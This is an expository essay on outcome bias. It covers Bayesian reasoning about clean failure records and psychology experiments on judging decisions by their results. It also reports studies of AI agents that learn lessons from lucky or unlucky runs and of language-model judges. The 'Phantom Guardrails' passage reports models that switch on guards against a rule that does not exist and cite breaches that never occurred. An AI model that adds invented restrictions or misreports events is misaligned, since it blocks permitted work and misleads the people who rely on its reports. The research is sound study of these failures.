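*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, warns against comparing driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. It adds that a good average can hide situations where the risk is high. Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

Waymo also pools the miles driven by successive versions of its software, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Pooling seems to violate the assumption of unchanged conditions, but it is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far. To decide whether a new version is fit to release, Waymo relies on tests of that version and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

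### Adding prior evidence about the design

Strigini later worked with Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others on conservative Bayesian inference, a method that gives a clean record more weight when other evidence supports it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend all of them. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as 50% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000. It then assumes the least favorable set of starting probabilities consistent with that belief.

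Let θ be the starting confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The team wants to claim that the rate is no higher than b, a less ambitious value. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n clean tasks, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

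With θ at 50%, ε at one in 100,000, b at one in 5,000 and n at 2,000, this comes to 59%. The earlier comparison gave the same figure, but it assumed that design A had one of two failure rates. Here 59% is a minimum, however the team spreads the rest of its belief.

The method also shows how much prior confidence the team needs. To be 95% sure after 2,000 clean tasks that design A fails no more than once in 5,000, it would have to start out about 93% sure that the rate is at most one in 100,000. Six clean weeks add two percentage points. With less initial confidence, the team needs a longer record:

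| Starting confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27,100 |
| 50% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 8,200 |
| 90% | 3,900 |

Under the rule of three, a team needs about 15,000 clean tasks to put the bound at one in 5,000. The Bayesian calculation requires no fewer tasks if the team starts at 50%, but considerably fewer if it starts at 90% and can justify that figure.

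Strong starting confidence is difficult to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, twelve earlier agents that all met the one-in-100,000 target would give a thirteenth a 93% chance of meeting it, as long as the new one is really similar. But showing by testing alone that the twelve met the target would take about 300,000 clean tasks for each agent. Such confidence is easier to justify for a simple part of the architecture, such as a spending limit, than for the model, because an engineer can read the limit's code and test it at its boundaries. The evidence has to be separate from the six clean weeks, or the team counts those weeks twice.

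Some statisticians object to aiming for conservative answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty, because a deliberately pessimistic number can lead to a worse decision later. For example, if the billing team compared a worst-case failure rate for design A with a best guess for design B, it might pay for approvals that aren't worth the money. Pretending to know nothing isn't safe either, because different ways of representing ignorance give different answers. After 2,000 clean tasks, treating all failure rates as equally likely predicts about 25 failures in the next 50,000 tasks, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, predicts about 12.

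The objection seems right when the team has to compare expected costs. A worst-case figure is more useful when an outsider has to accept a safety claim and has reason to distrust the team's optimism.

### Finding rare failures of a language model

A team can run a language model on the same task as often as it likes, which allows some measurements that aren't possible with cars and aircraft. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 billing tasks have a confusing layout that makes the agent enter a wrong amount 1% of the time. If the team runs each task once, it has about an 82% chance of seeing no errors. If it runs each task 50 times, it would see about ten errors on average, concentrated in those 20 tasks, which would help the team find the cause.

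The 100,000 runs are not independent, though. They would measure the agent's reliability on those tasks very well but add little to what the team knows about layouts it hasn't collected. If some layout always causes an error, the upper bound on how often it comes up in real work is still about 3/2,000.

A team can sometimes work out how likely an error is without repeated runs. A language model produces text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the supplier makes these probabilities available, the team can multiply them along a particular wrong answer to get that answer's probability, even if it is one in a million and the model has never produced it. This works best for an error with a fixed wording, such as $9,000 in place of $90, and less well for an agent that can go wrong in many ways over a long series of steps.

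The team can also test difficult tasks more often than they occur in practice and then correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is a bulk price change. If the team tests 1,000 of these changes and finds ten failures, the failure rate for bulk price changes is about 1%, so they cause about one failure per 100,000 real tasks. Finding ten such failures in ordinary use would take about a million tasks. The calculation is only as accurate as the team's estimate of how common bulk price changes are, and it leaves out any difficult kind of task that nobody thought to test.

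## Experiments on people who judge decisions by their results

The calculations so far show how much a clean record should change someone's opinion of a design. Psychologists have measured how much results actually change people's opinions, usually by showing them the same decision with different outcomes. The experimenters state the odds in advance, so the outcome reveals nothing about what the decision-maker knew.

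### Surgery, gambles and cards

Baron and Hershey ran five such experiments with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), where 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good choices. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

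Seven pairs of cases differed only in how they ended, and the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when they turned out well. The gap was 1.23 points for a physician choosing between two equally good tests, and almost zero for one who ordered a pointless test before treating an infected foot. Baron and Hershey had chosen the 8% death rate because, in pilot tests, it made the heart operation look like a difficult decision. Results may affect ratings less when a decision is obviously good or bad.

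The students might have suspected that a physician knew more than was in the description. But they also rated decisions made by patients 0.48 points higher on average when those decisions succeeded.

When the decision is a gamble with known odds, readers have even less reason to suspect that the decision maker knew something they didn't. In another experiment, 40 students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300, and were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such pairs, ratings were about 10 points higher after a win.

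The students also reacted to results that never happened. When the man took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Suppose the billing company's team had chosen design B, and in six weeks the reviewers had approved every change without finding a mistake. Everyone would then know that design A would have done equally well over those weeks and cost $10,000 less. The experiment suggests that people would think less of the decision to pay for approvals, although it might have been right.

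In the experiment with the clearest wrong answer, each participant saw only one result. Baron asked 111 students in a class on thinking and decision making to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One was an ordinary deck of 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up. In one version the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then the ordinary deck, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after the draws, the students said whether they would let the classmate choose again, at various prices.

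After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, even though the losing classmate had made better decisions. A black card from the mystery deck suggests that it contains many black cards, which is a reason to switch to the ordinary deck. A red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck, but the winning classmate didn't stay.

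Across all versions of the experiment, 67 of the 111 students didn't change their answers at all. In the other four experiments, every student rated both versions of a case, which makes it possible to count how often the result made a difference:

| What students rated | Higher rating with the better result | Same rating | Higher rating with the worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions (20 students) | 44% | 46% | 9% |
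| Medical decisions (41 students) | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Decisions to take a gamble (40 students) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| A physician's competence (25 students) | 27% | 62% | 11% |

Many students in the first experiment remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so these figures probably understate how much a result matters to someone who sees only one version.

The competence ratings are closest to the billing team's situation because they concern the future. The students predicted, for the benefit of prospective patients, how good a decision maker the physician would be on a scale from 0 to 100. Baron and Hershey told them that hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician had no say in who did it, so surgical skill could not explain the result. Students who had said that the result shouldn't count still rated physicians slightly higher after a good result, by 3.4 points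 on average.

### Why results sway people who reject them

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet they had rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher than failures.

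One explanation is that a result draws attention to some arguments and away from others. A death on the operating table makes the risk of death more prominent, even to someone who tries to imagine not knowing about the death. Baron and Hershey tested this explanation by asking students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. When a physician had decided on surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments in favor after a good result. They didn't do so when a patient had decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Baron and Hershey couldn't explain the discrepancy, and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

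Some students gave other reasons when they defended using results. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as though luck were a stable trait. Others relied on the rule that results indicate how well someone decided. Baron and Hershey consider this a good rule in general, but they designed the cases so that it wouldn't apply. The bias may largely be a useful habit that people keep applying even when they already have the relevant facts.

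People may also not fully believe the facts they are given. A student who reads that 8% of patients die, and then that this patient died, may decide that the risk was higher than 8%. Baron and Hershey concede that this could have happened in their experiments. They would still call it a bias unless the student had a good reason to distrust the figure.

### The replication

An experiment with 20 students can't measure the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their main hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data, which prevents researchers from afterwards choosing the analysis with the most striking result. Each participant read one version of the case, in which either the physician or the patient chose surgery, and the operation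 either succeeded or failed.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.10 would mean a nearly 80% chance that a randomly chosen person who read about the physician's success rated the decision higher than one who read about the failure. On average, people who read about the failure still rated the decision as more right than wrong.

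The corresponding effects in the original experiment were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. The new effects are much larger, probably in part because participants couldn't repeat an earlier answer from memory. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, since the two designs measure different things. Before participants rated the case, they also had to answer questions about it, including whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn extra attention to the result.

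Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, the participants tended to say that they should take the outcome into account. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The effect size was 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

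So most people in the larger sample were not breaking a rule they accepted. Some may have taken "evaluating the decision" to include how it turned out, as people do when they call a purchase a bad decision because the product broke. If so, the average effect is a poor measure of faulty reasoning. That wouldn't reassure a company, though, because a board that thinks results should count will use them whether or not it knows the odds.

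Participants' explanations for their ratings also give some support to the idea that results direct attention. Among people who read about the physician, 29 of 175 raised an ethical concern when the operation failed, compared with 16 of 177 when it succeeded. The concern was typically that the patient should have made the choice, an objection that is equally valid however the operation ends.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked how responsible the decision maker was, and whether most people would have made the same choice. Participants assigned more responsibility after a success (6.01 on a 7-point scale) than after a failure (5.51). This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that people hold a driver more responsible for a severe accident than for a mild one. After a success, participants also thought more people would have chosen to operate. In an exploratory analysis, this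 belief explained roughly 15% of the bias.

Neither the original experiment nor the replication included a group that read the case without an ending, so the experiments can't show whether a success raises people's opinion of a decision, a failure lowers it, or both. This matters for the billing team, which has had only a good result. The near-miss experiments give more direct evidence about good results.

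### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed mission or a near miss. The raters judged the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and judged the manager whose mission failed quite differently. The near miss's good outcome appears to have led them to overlook a weakness they had been told about.

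Other experiments tested whether near misses affect what people do next. In one, students ran a simulated vehicle from day to day, could consult estimates of damage to its wheels, and received payoffs. In another, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only some people read a final paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

That choice might have been reasonable, because coming through an unknown danger unharmed is some evidence that the danger is small. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation didn't fit well. People who knew about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A written estimate may therefore protect a team less than it seems to. The billing team could keep the same failure rate in its files for a year and still grow more comfortable with it.

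The proper response to a near miss depends on what the team can see. Suppose, as before, that a flawed design A makes a serious error once in 500 tasks, that a sound one does so once in 10,000, and that only one serious error in ten leads to a loss. The team starts with a 50% estimate that design A is sound and checks the traces of all 2,000 tasks:

| Serious errors found, none of them harmful | Chance that A is sound |
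|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 10% |

The loss report would show zero in every row. A team that counted the two harmless errors as successes would keep a design that is very probably flawed.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying amounts of real experience with the hazards.

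In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if it reassures people and "vulnerable" if it alarms them. In one of her examples, a house escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe, or that only the trees saved it. She explains the difference through memory. A vulnerable near miss leaves people with an image of harm, which affects how dangerous the next event feels but not how likely they think it is.

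The two interpretations may not affect people equally. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace-safety specialists, reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. It also indicates that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about none. If so, describing an event as a narrow escape mostly removes the false comfort and adds little extra caution.

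This is still useful to a team that writes incident reports. For example, the billing agent credited $9,000 instead of $90 to an account that was already closed. The team could accurately write "No financial impact", but readers are likely to settle on the reassuring interpretation. "The company would have lost $8,910 if the account had been open" is equally accurate and makes it clear that no control worked.

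Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. In an experiment, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with near-miss information were less likely to buy flood insurance. Evidence from a real storm is less clear. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. According to Dillon's article, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary first evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about the second. The two findings are compatible, because an unnecessary evacuation differs somewhat from a danger that people ignored and survived. Together they suggest that one lucky escape needn't outweigh everything else a person knows about a hazard.

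### Comparing both results side by side

People who judge a decision differently depending on its result might notice the inconsistency if they saw both results. This possibility particularly interests philosophers because it bears on the puzzle of moral luck. Suppose two drivers are equally careless, but only one hits a pedestrian. Many philosophers assume that people blame that driver more, and they find it hard to say whether this can be fair when the drivers differ only in luck.

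In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested how luck affects moral judgment. When participants judged a lucky and an unlucky person together, under conditions that encouraged reflection, the vast majority considered the two equally blameworthy. When separate groups judged one person each, they judged the unlucky person more harshly. Kneer and Machery argue that the result caused this difference only indirectly, because people who learn that harm occurred also take the harm to have been more probable for the person who acted.

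Baron and Hershey stated the odds to keep hindsight from changing raters' beliefs about how likely the result was. The surgery and roulette experiments suggest that the result still has some effect on judgments when the odds are stated, unless raters privately disbelieved them. In ordinary life and in most companies, nobody states the odds, and a large part of the unfairness may come from mistaken beliefs about how likely the result was. A dated note of the team's estimates can partly correct those beliefs.

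Baron and Hershey's students also saw both versions of a case, and results still affected many of their ratings. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Baron and Hershey placed matching cases as far apart in the questionnaire as they could, so students had to remember the first version to compare it with the second. Many students gave both versions equal ratings. An average can shift when only a minority responds to the result, so successes can get higher ratings on average even if most people treat the two versions alike. Judging blame is also different from judging how good someone's thinking was.

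Comparison seems to reduce outcome bias less well when the two people differ in more than luck. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments in which participants judged someone with fair intentions and a bad result, someone with selfish intentions and a good result, or both together. According to Aiyer and colleagues' summary, drawing attention to people's intentions before asking for a judgment helped, especially when participants judged more than one person. Side-by-side judgment was evidently not enough by itself, since the reminder about intentions still reduced the bias.

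The result of Sezer and colleagues needs independent confirmation. Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper, and it is included in Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for papers she co-wrote and lets her co-authors explain whether they chose to retract them.

The difference between these experiments affects how a company might use them. A board could ask what it would have thought of the launch of design A if the same six weeks had ended with a $2 million loss. Only luck differs in that comparison, as it did for Kneer and Machery's participants, and a board member who would have called the launch reckless has a reason to reconsider calling it prudent. Comparing a careless team that has a clean record with a careful team that has had a loss is more like the task that Sezer and colleagues set. For that comparison, the board would probably do better to read how each team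 made its decision before seeing any results. The poker players had a simpler method, which was to leave out how a hand ended, but a board that already knows the result can't use it.

Experiments in which each person sees one result are the better guide to what happens without such precautions, since a board normally sees only one. But they measure a difference between groups, so they can't identify which individuals the result swayed. Experiments in which everyone sees both results can identify those individuals and show what people endorse after reflection, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in an ordinary meeting.

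### Who took part

Most of the participants were students or people who answer online questionnaires, and most judged a short written case about a stranger. The cases stated every relevant probability, which people almost never know at work. The experiments therefore isolate the bias well, but they are a poor guide to how much it would distort a review in which people have logs, colleagues to argue with and several days to think. It is hard to guess whether the bias would be larger or smaller in such a review, because more information and time could reduce it, while personal stakes and uncertain odds could increase it.

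Experience seems to protect people only partly from outcome bias. NASA staff, who know about engineering risk, rated the lucky manager about as favorably as the successful one. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which seniority weakened the bias. They also cite an experiment in which peer reviewers received two versions of a forged manuscript, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other no effect. Reviewers recommended the positive version for publication more often, but they may legitimately think that a positive finding will interest readers more, so this is weaker evidence about how they judged the quality of the research.

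Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey studied outcome bias and close calls in pilots' decisions about the weather. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* notes that most of the participants flew smaller aircraft and had limited flight experience, so the work may not apply to airline crews. Still, unlike students rating an imaginary operation, pilots have a personal reason to judge weather decisions well.

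None of these experiments asked engineers to judge a software system they ran themselves, let alone an AI agent. The NASA staff come closest, but they were rating someone else's mission. Baron and Hershey suspected that people show the same bias about their own decisions, but didn't test it. They based this on earlier experiments in which unforeseeable consequences changed how much people said they had enjoyed a task they had agreed to do. They thought that people who judge themselves by results could become smug after good luck and blame themselves after bad luck. The billing team is asking to keep a design it chose, so it has more reason than an outside rater to treat its six quiet weeks as evidence that it chose well.

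## Experiments on AI models that judge or learn from results

A company that runs AI agents may leave some of the judging to software. Many agents now write lessons from their own runs and read them before later ones, and language models often grade other agents' work. If such a model gives too much weight to results, the bias is built into the deployment and can affect every run, even if the team understands the role of luck.

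### Hindsight in language models

Early tests gave models the same short cases that psychologists had given to people. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues ran Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Each model first estimated the probability of a bad outcome. The researchers then told it either that harm had followed or that none had, and it rated the probability again, along with the recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment of the person in the case.

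The largest effect of the outcome among people was a d of 0.83, while the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. (Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers out of 100.) The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same gap between averages would give the models nearly twice the d. This explains part of the difference but isn't enough to explain the largest effects.

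When GPT-4 saw both endings together, it rated them the same for probability, recklessness and negligence, but it still assigned more blame and punishment when harm followed. The outcome still had large effects on most of Claude 2.1's ratings, and its effects on most of Llama 2's ratings grew. Side-by-side comparison reduces the influence of outcomes on people's judgments, but it did so for only some of these models, all of which are now several generations old.

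*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also tested for hindsight bias, and counted a shift toward the true value as a sign of it. But such a shift isn't always a mistake. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a forum post, treats a person's earlier probability as something they can be unsure of, like a stranger's height. Learning that an event happened can then reasonably raise their estimate of how likely they had thought it was. That reasoning doesn't apply to the models that Almeida and colleagues tested, because they could see their earlier estimates. But they weren't told the true odds, and harm is some evidence that the risk was high, so raising their estimates of the risk may still have been reasonable.

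Language models also have a kind of hindsight from their training data. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit method applied to 15 models, gives the example of asking a model to propose trades as though it were September 2008. The model may draw on what it has read about the following months. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that later events often influenced models' answers even when the prompt set an explicit cutoff date.

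This matters if a company asks a model to review a famous past decision. It matters much less for the billing team's launch, which no model has read about. A model has an advantage in judging that launch because the board already knows about the six quiet weeks, while the company can give the model the launch documents and leave out the results, as the poker players left out the end of a hand.

### Lessons from lucky and unlucky runs

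An agent that learns from its own runs has to use their results. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) studied models that chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The models tended to value a reward by how it compared with the others on offer, so an option could look good only because the alternative was poor. Pointing out these comparisons in the prompt improved choices within familiar sets of options but worsened them in new sets.

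*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a written lesson can carry the effect of luck from one run into the next. The experiment used instructions from ReasoningBank, a method for giving agents a memory. ReasoningBank has one instruction for drawing lessons from successful runs and another for failed runs.

Nakayashiki created 256 artificial tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Helzner notes that compiling a key of correct choices is often impractical for real decisions, but in these tasks the log showed which tool was the correct choice.

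The experiment then went through these steps:

1. In a scripted run, an agent used either the better or the worse tool. Nakayashiki assigned the result, which was a success or a temporary failure.
2. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it.
3. A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. The note was the lesson, a lesson from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact or a bare instruction to use the worse tool.
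4. The new session named the tool it would use first in the next run.

The session in the last two steps already had the evidence behind the lesson, so the lesson was no new reason to switch tools. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). Counting one more failure lowers the better tool's success rate to 83.8%.

Nakayashiki fixed the design and analysis before the main run, which used 11 models and produced 90,084 answers. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool:

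| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The main measure was the effect of the result with the lesson minus its effect with the irrelevant note. For the better tool, this was (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). For the worse tool, it was (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5).

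The lessons had almost no effect after a lucky success, the case most like the billing team's. The surgery experiments couldn't show whether a success raises people's opinion of a decision or a failure lowers it. In these models, nearly all the change came after failures.

This result is less reassuring for the billing team than it sounds, because the models had a log of at least 180 runs showing that the lucky tool was the worse one. The team has no such log for design A and knows little about it beyond its six clean weeks. A success might mislead a model in the team's position much more easily, but Nakayashiki didn't test that.

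The asymmetry may also come from the instructions. After a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to work out why the run failed and to provide recovery procedures, which presupposes that something should change. The scripts also differed, because the agent gave a reason for its choice only when it picked the better tool.

Not every switch after a failure was clearly a mistake. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. The effect was 18.1 points in the other half, where the note was missing and a model could reasonably suspect that the tool that had just failed was still broken.

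Nakayashiki's example lessons suggest how the switch happens. In several, the advice was to try the other tool if one failed during a run. This is sensible, but in the next session the agent applied it when choosing its first tool for a new run. Grok 4.7 went further in one lesson, calling the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was normal variation and that the agent should keep using the better tool.

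### Differences between models and instructions

The average conceals large differences between models. Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. One added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The other used a single instruction for successes and failures, and invited the model to state if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

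| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
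| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4, so a company can't assume that a memory system that works well with one model will work well with another. The changes may also have a downside. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so nobody knows whether a model with the altered instructions would still learn from a failure if a tool had really broken.

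A security test that checks only whether a model obeys orders in its saved notes might miss the problem. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 were both influenced by lessons they had written themselves, but when the saved note simply ordered them to use the worse tool first, Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times.

In the sample task, the worse tool fails about 24 percentage points more often than the better one. Choosing it in an extra 11% of runs would therefore cause fewer than three additional failures per 100 runs, and only in runs that follow a chance failure. That is a small increase, although a lesson that stays in memory could keep causing extra failures. Nakayashiki tested only one lesson, which the models read once, and it had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect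 of mentioning the failure a second time. Nakayashiki did much of the work with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that never switched, though a fixed rule scored the answers.

### When lessons accumulate

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that kept adding to their memory over a long series of web tasks. They ran each experiment three times. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without a memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across two memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, the spread between runs was wider with memory than without in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but an increase makes sense because what an agent writes down depends on how its early tasks went. Early luck can therefore compound, as in Denrell and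 Liu's simulation, where early success makes later success more likely.

The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on one set of tasks by an average of 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the tasks were shuffled, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The memories may be part of the cause. Some of them recommended actions that were impossible in the agents' environment, and Nakayashiki notes that grading errors also produced false memories in this study.

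Some systems let a model add controls to an agent as well as write lessons. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that read records of a board game and could switch on a guard against breaches of a "special rule". No such rule existed, and every move in the records was legal. When the records contained repeated moves to the same square, the models switched on the guard in 15 of 60 runs and cited breaches that had never occurred. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15. Without the repeated moves, the models did not switch on the guard in any of the 60 runs. They also stopped inventing breaches when the instruction no longer assumed that failures had occurred, at least when they made a single proposal.

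A guard like this will have a perfect record, because the failure it guards against never happens. A system that keeps every change that isn't followed by failures will keep the guard forever. It would also keep an approval step that the billing team added, at $5 a task, to prevent an imaginary error.

### Language models that grade other agents

A team that doesn't want to rely on results alone can ask a language model to read an agent's traces and grade how the agent worked. But such judges may have the same bias the team is trying to avoid. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that a judge may ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final answer is right.

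*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a grade adds when the team already knows the visible result and the cost of a run. Agents wrote tests for 158 known bugs in seven software projects. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. The agents had only the unfixed code, so they could see that a test failed but not whether it failed because of the bug. The researchers later checked each test against the real fix, which the judges in the main experiment had not seen either. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that ran and failed, but only 208 of those tests were good.

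Five judges, all versions of the open model Qwen3, graded every run. They had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. Yan and colleagues scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good run ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Information used to predict whether the test is good | AUC |
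|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 |
| Visible result, cost and the largest judge's grade | 0.876 |
| Visible result, cost and eight simple counts | 0.827 |
| Visible result, cost, eight simple counts and the largest judge's grade | 0.847 |

The largest judge added 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.095. The four smaller ones added between 0.014 and 0.023, too little to distinguish from zero, even when one of them reasoned before grading. Gemma-3-27B, a judge from another family and similar in size to the largest, added 0.049. Yan and colleagues didn't test the much more capable models that a company might use today.

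The simple counts included how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests. With these in the prediction, the largest judge's grade raised the AUC by only 0.020, and Yan and colleagues conclude that counting recovers most of what the judge contributes. The counts are easy to log, but these figures are weak evidence that they can replace a judge. The counts alone raised the AUC by just 0.001. The judge's contribution shrank because adding the counts to a prediction that already included the grade made it worse, possibly because the counts made it less reliable for projects it hadn't been fitted to.

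### Showing the judge the result

In another version of the experiment, Yan and colleagues told the largest judge the visible result before it graded a run. The AUC of its grades alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. This shows that the result influenced the judge, but it doesn't prove bias, because the result was real evidence. Every good test was among those that ran and failed, so a judge that ignored the result would have made worse predictions. An experiment on bias would have to show judges the same work with randomly assigned results, as Baron and Hershey did with surgery.

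A grade that depends on the outcome no longer measures the process separately. Suppose the billing team tells a judge that there were no losses in six weeks, and the judge gives the traces a high grade for that reason alone. The clean record had already raised the chance that design A is sound from 50% to 59%. If the team treats the grade as independent evidence of the same strength, its estimate rises to 68%, although it has learned nothing new.

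Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. Adding the informed judge's grades to a prediction based on the visible result and cost appeared to improve it by 0.056. When the prediction also included the original grades and let their weight depend on the visible result, the remaining gain was indistinguishable from zero. A team that wants to combine a process grade with a clean record should therefore withhold the record from the judge.

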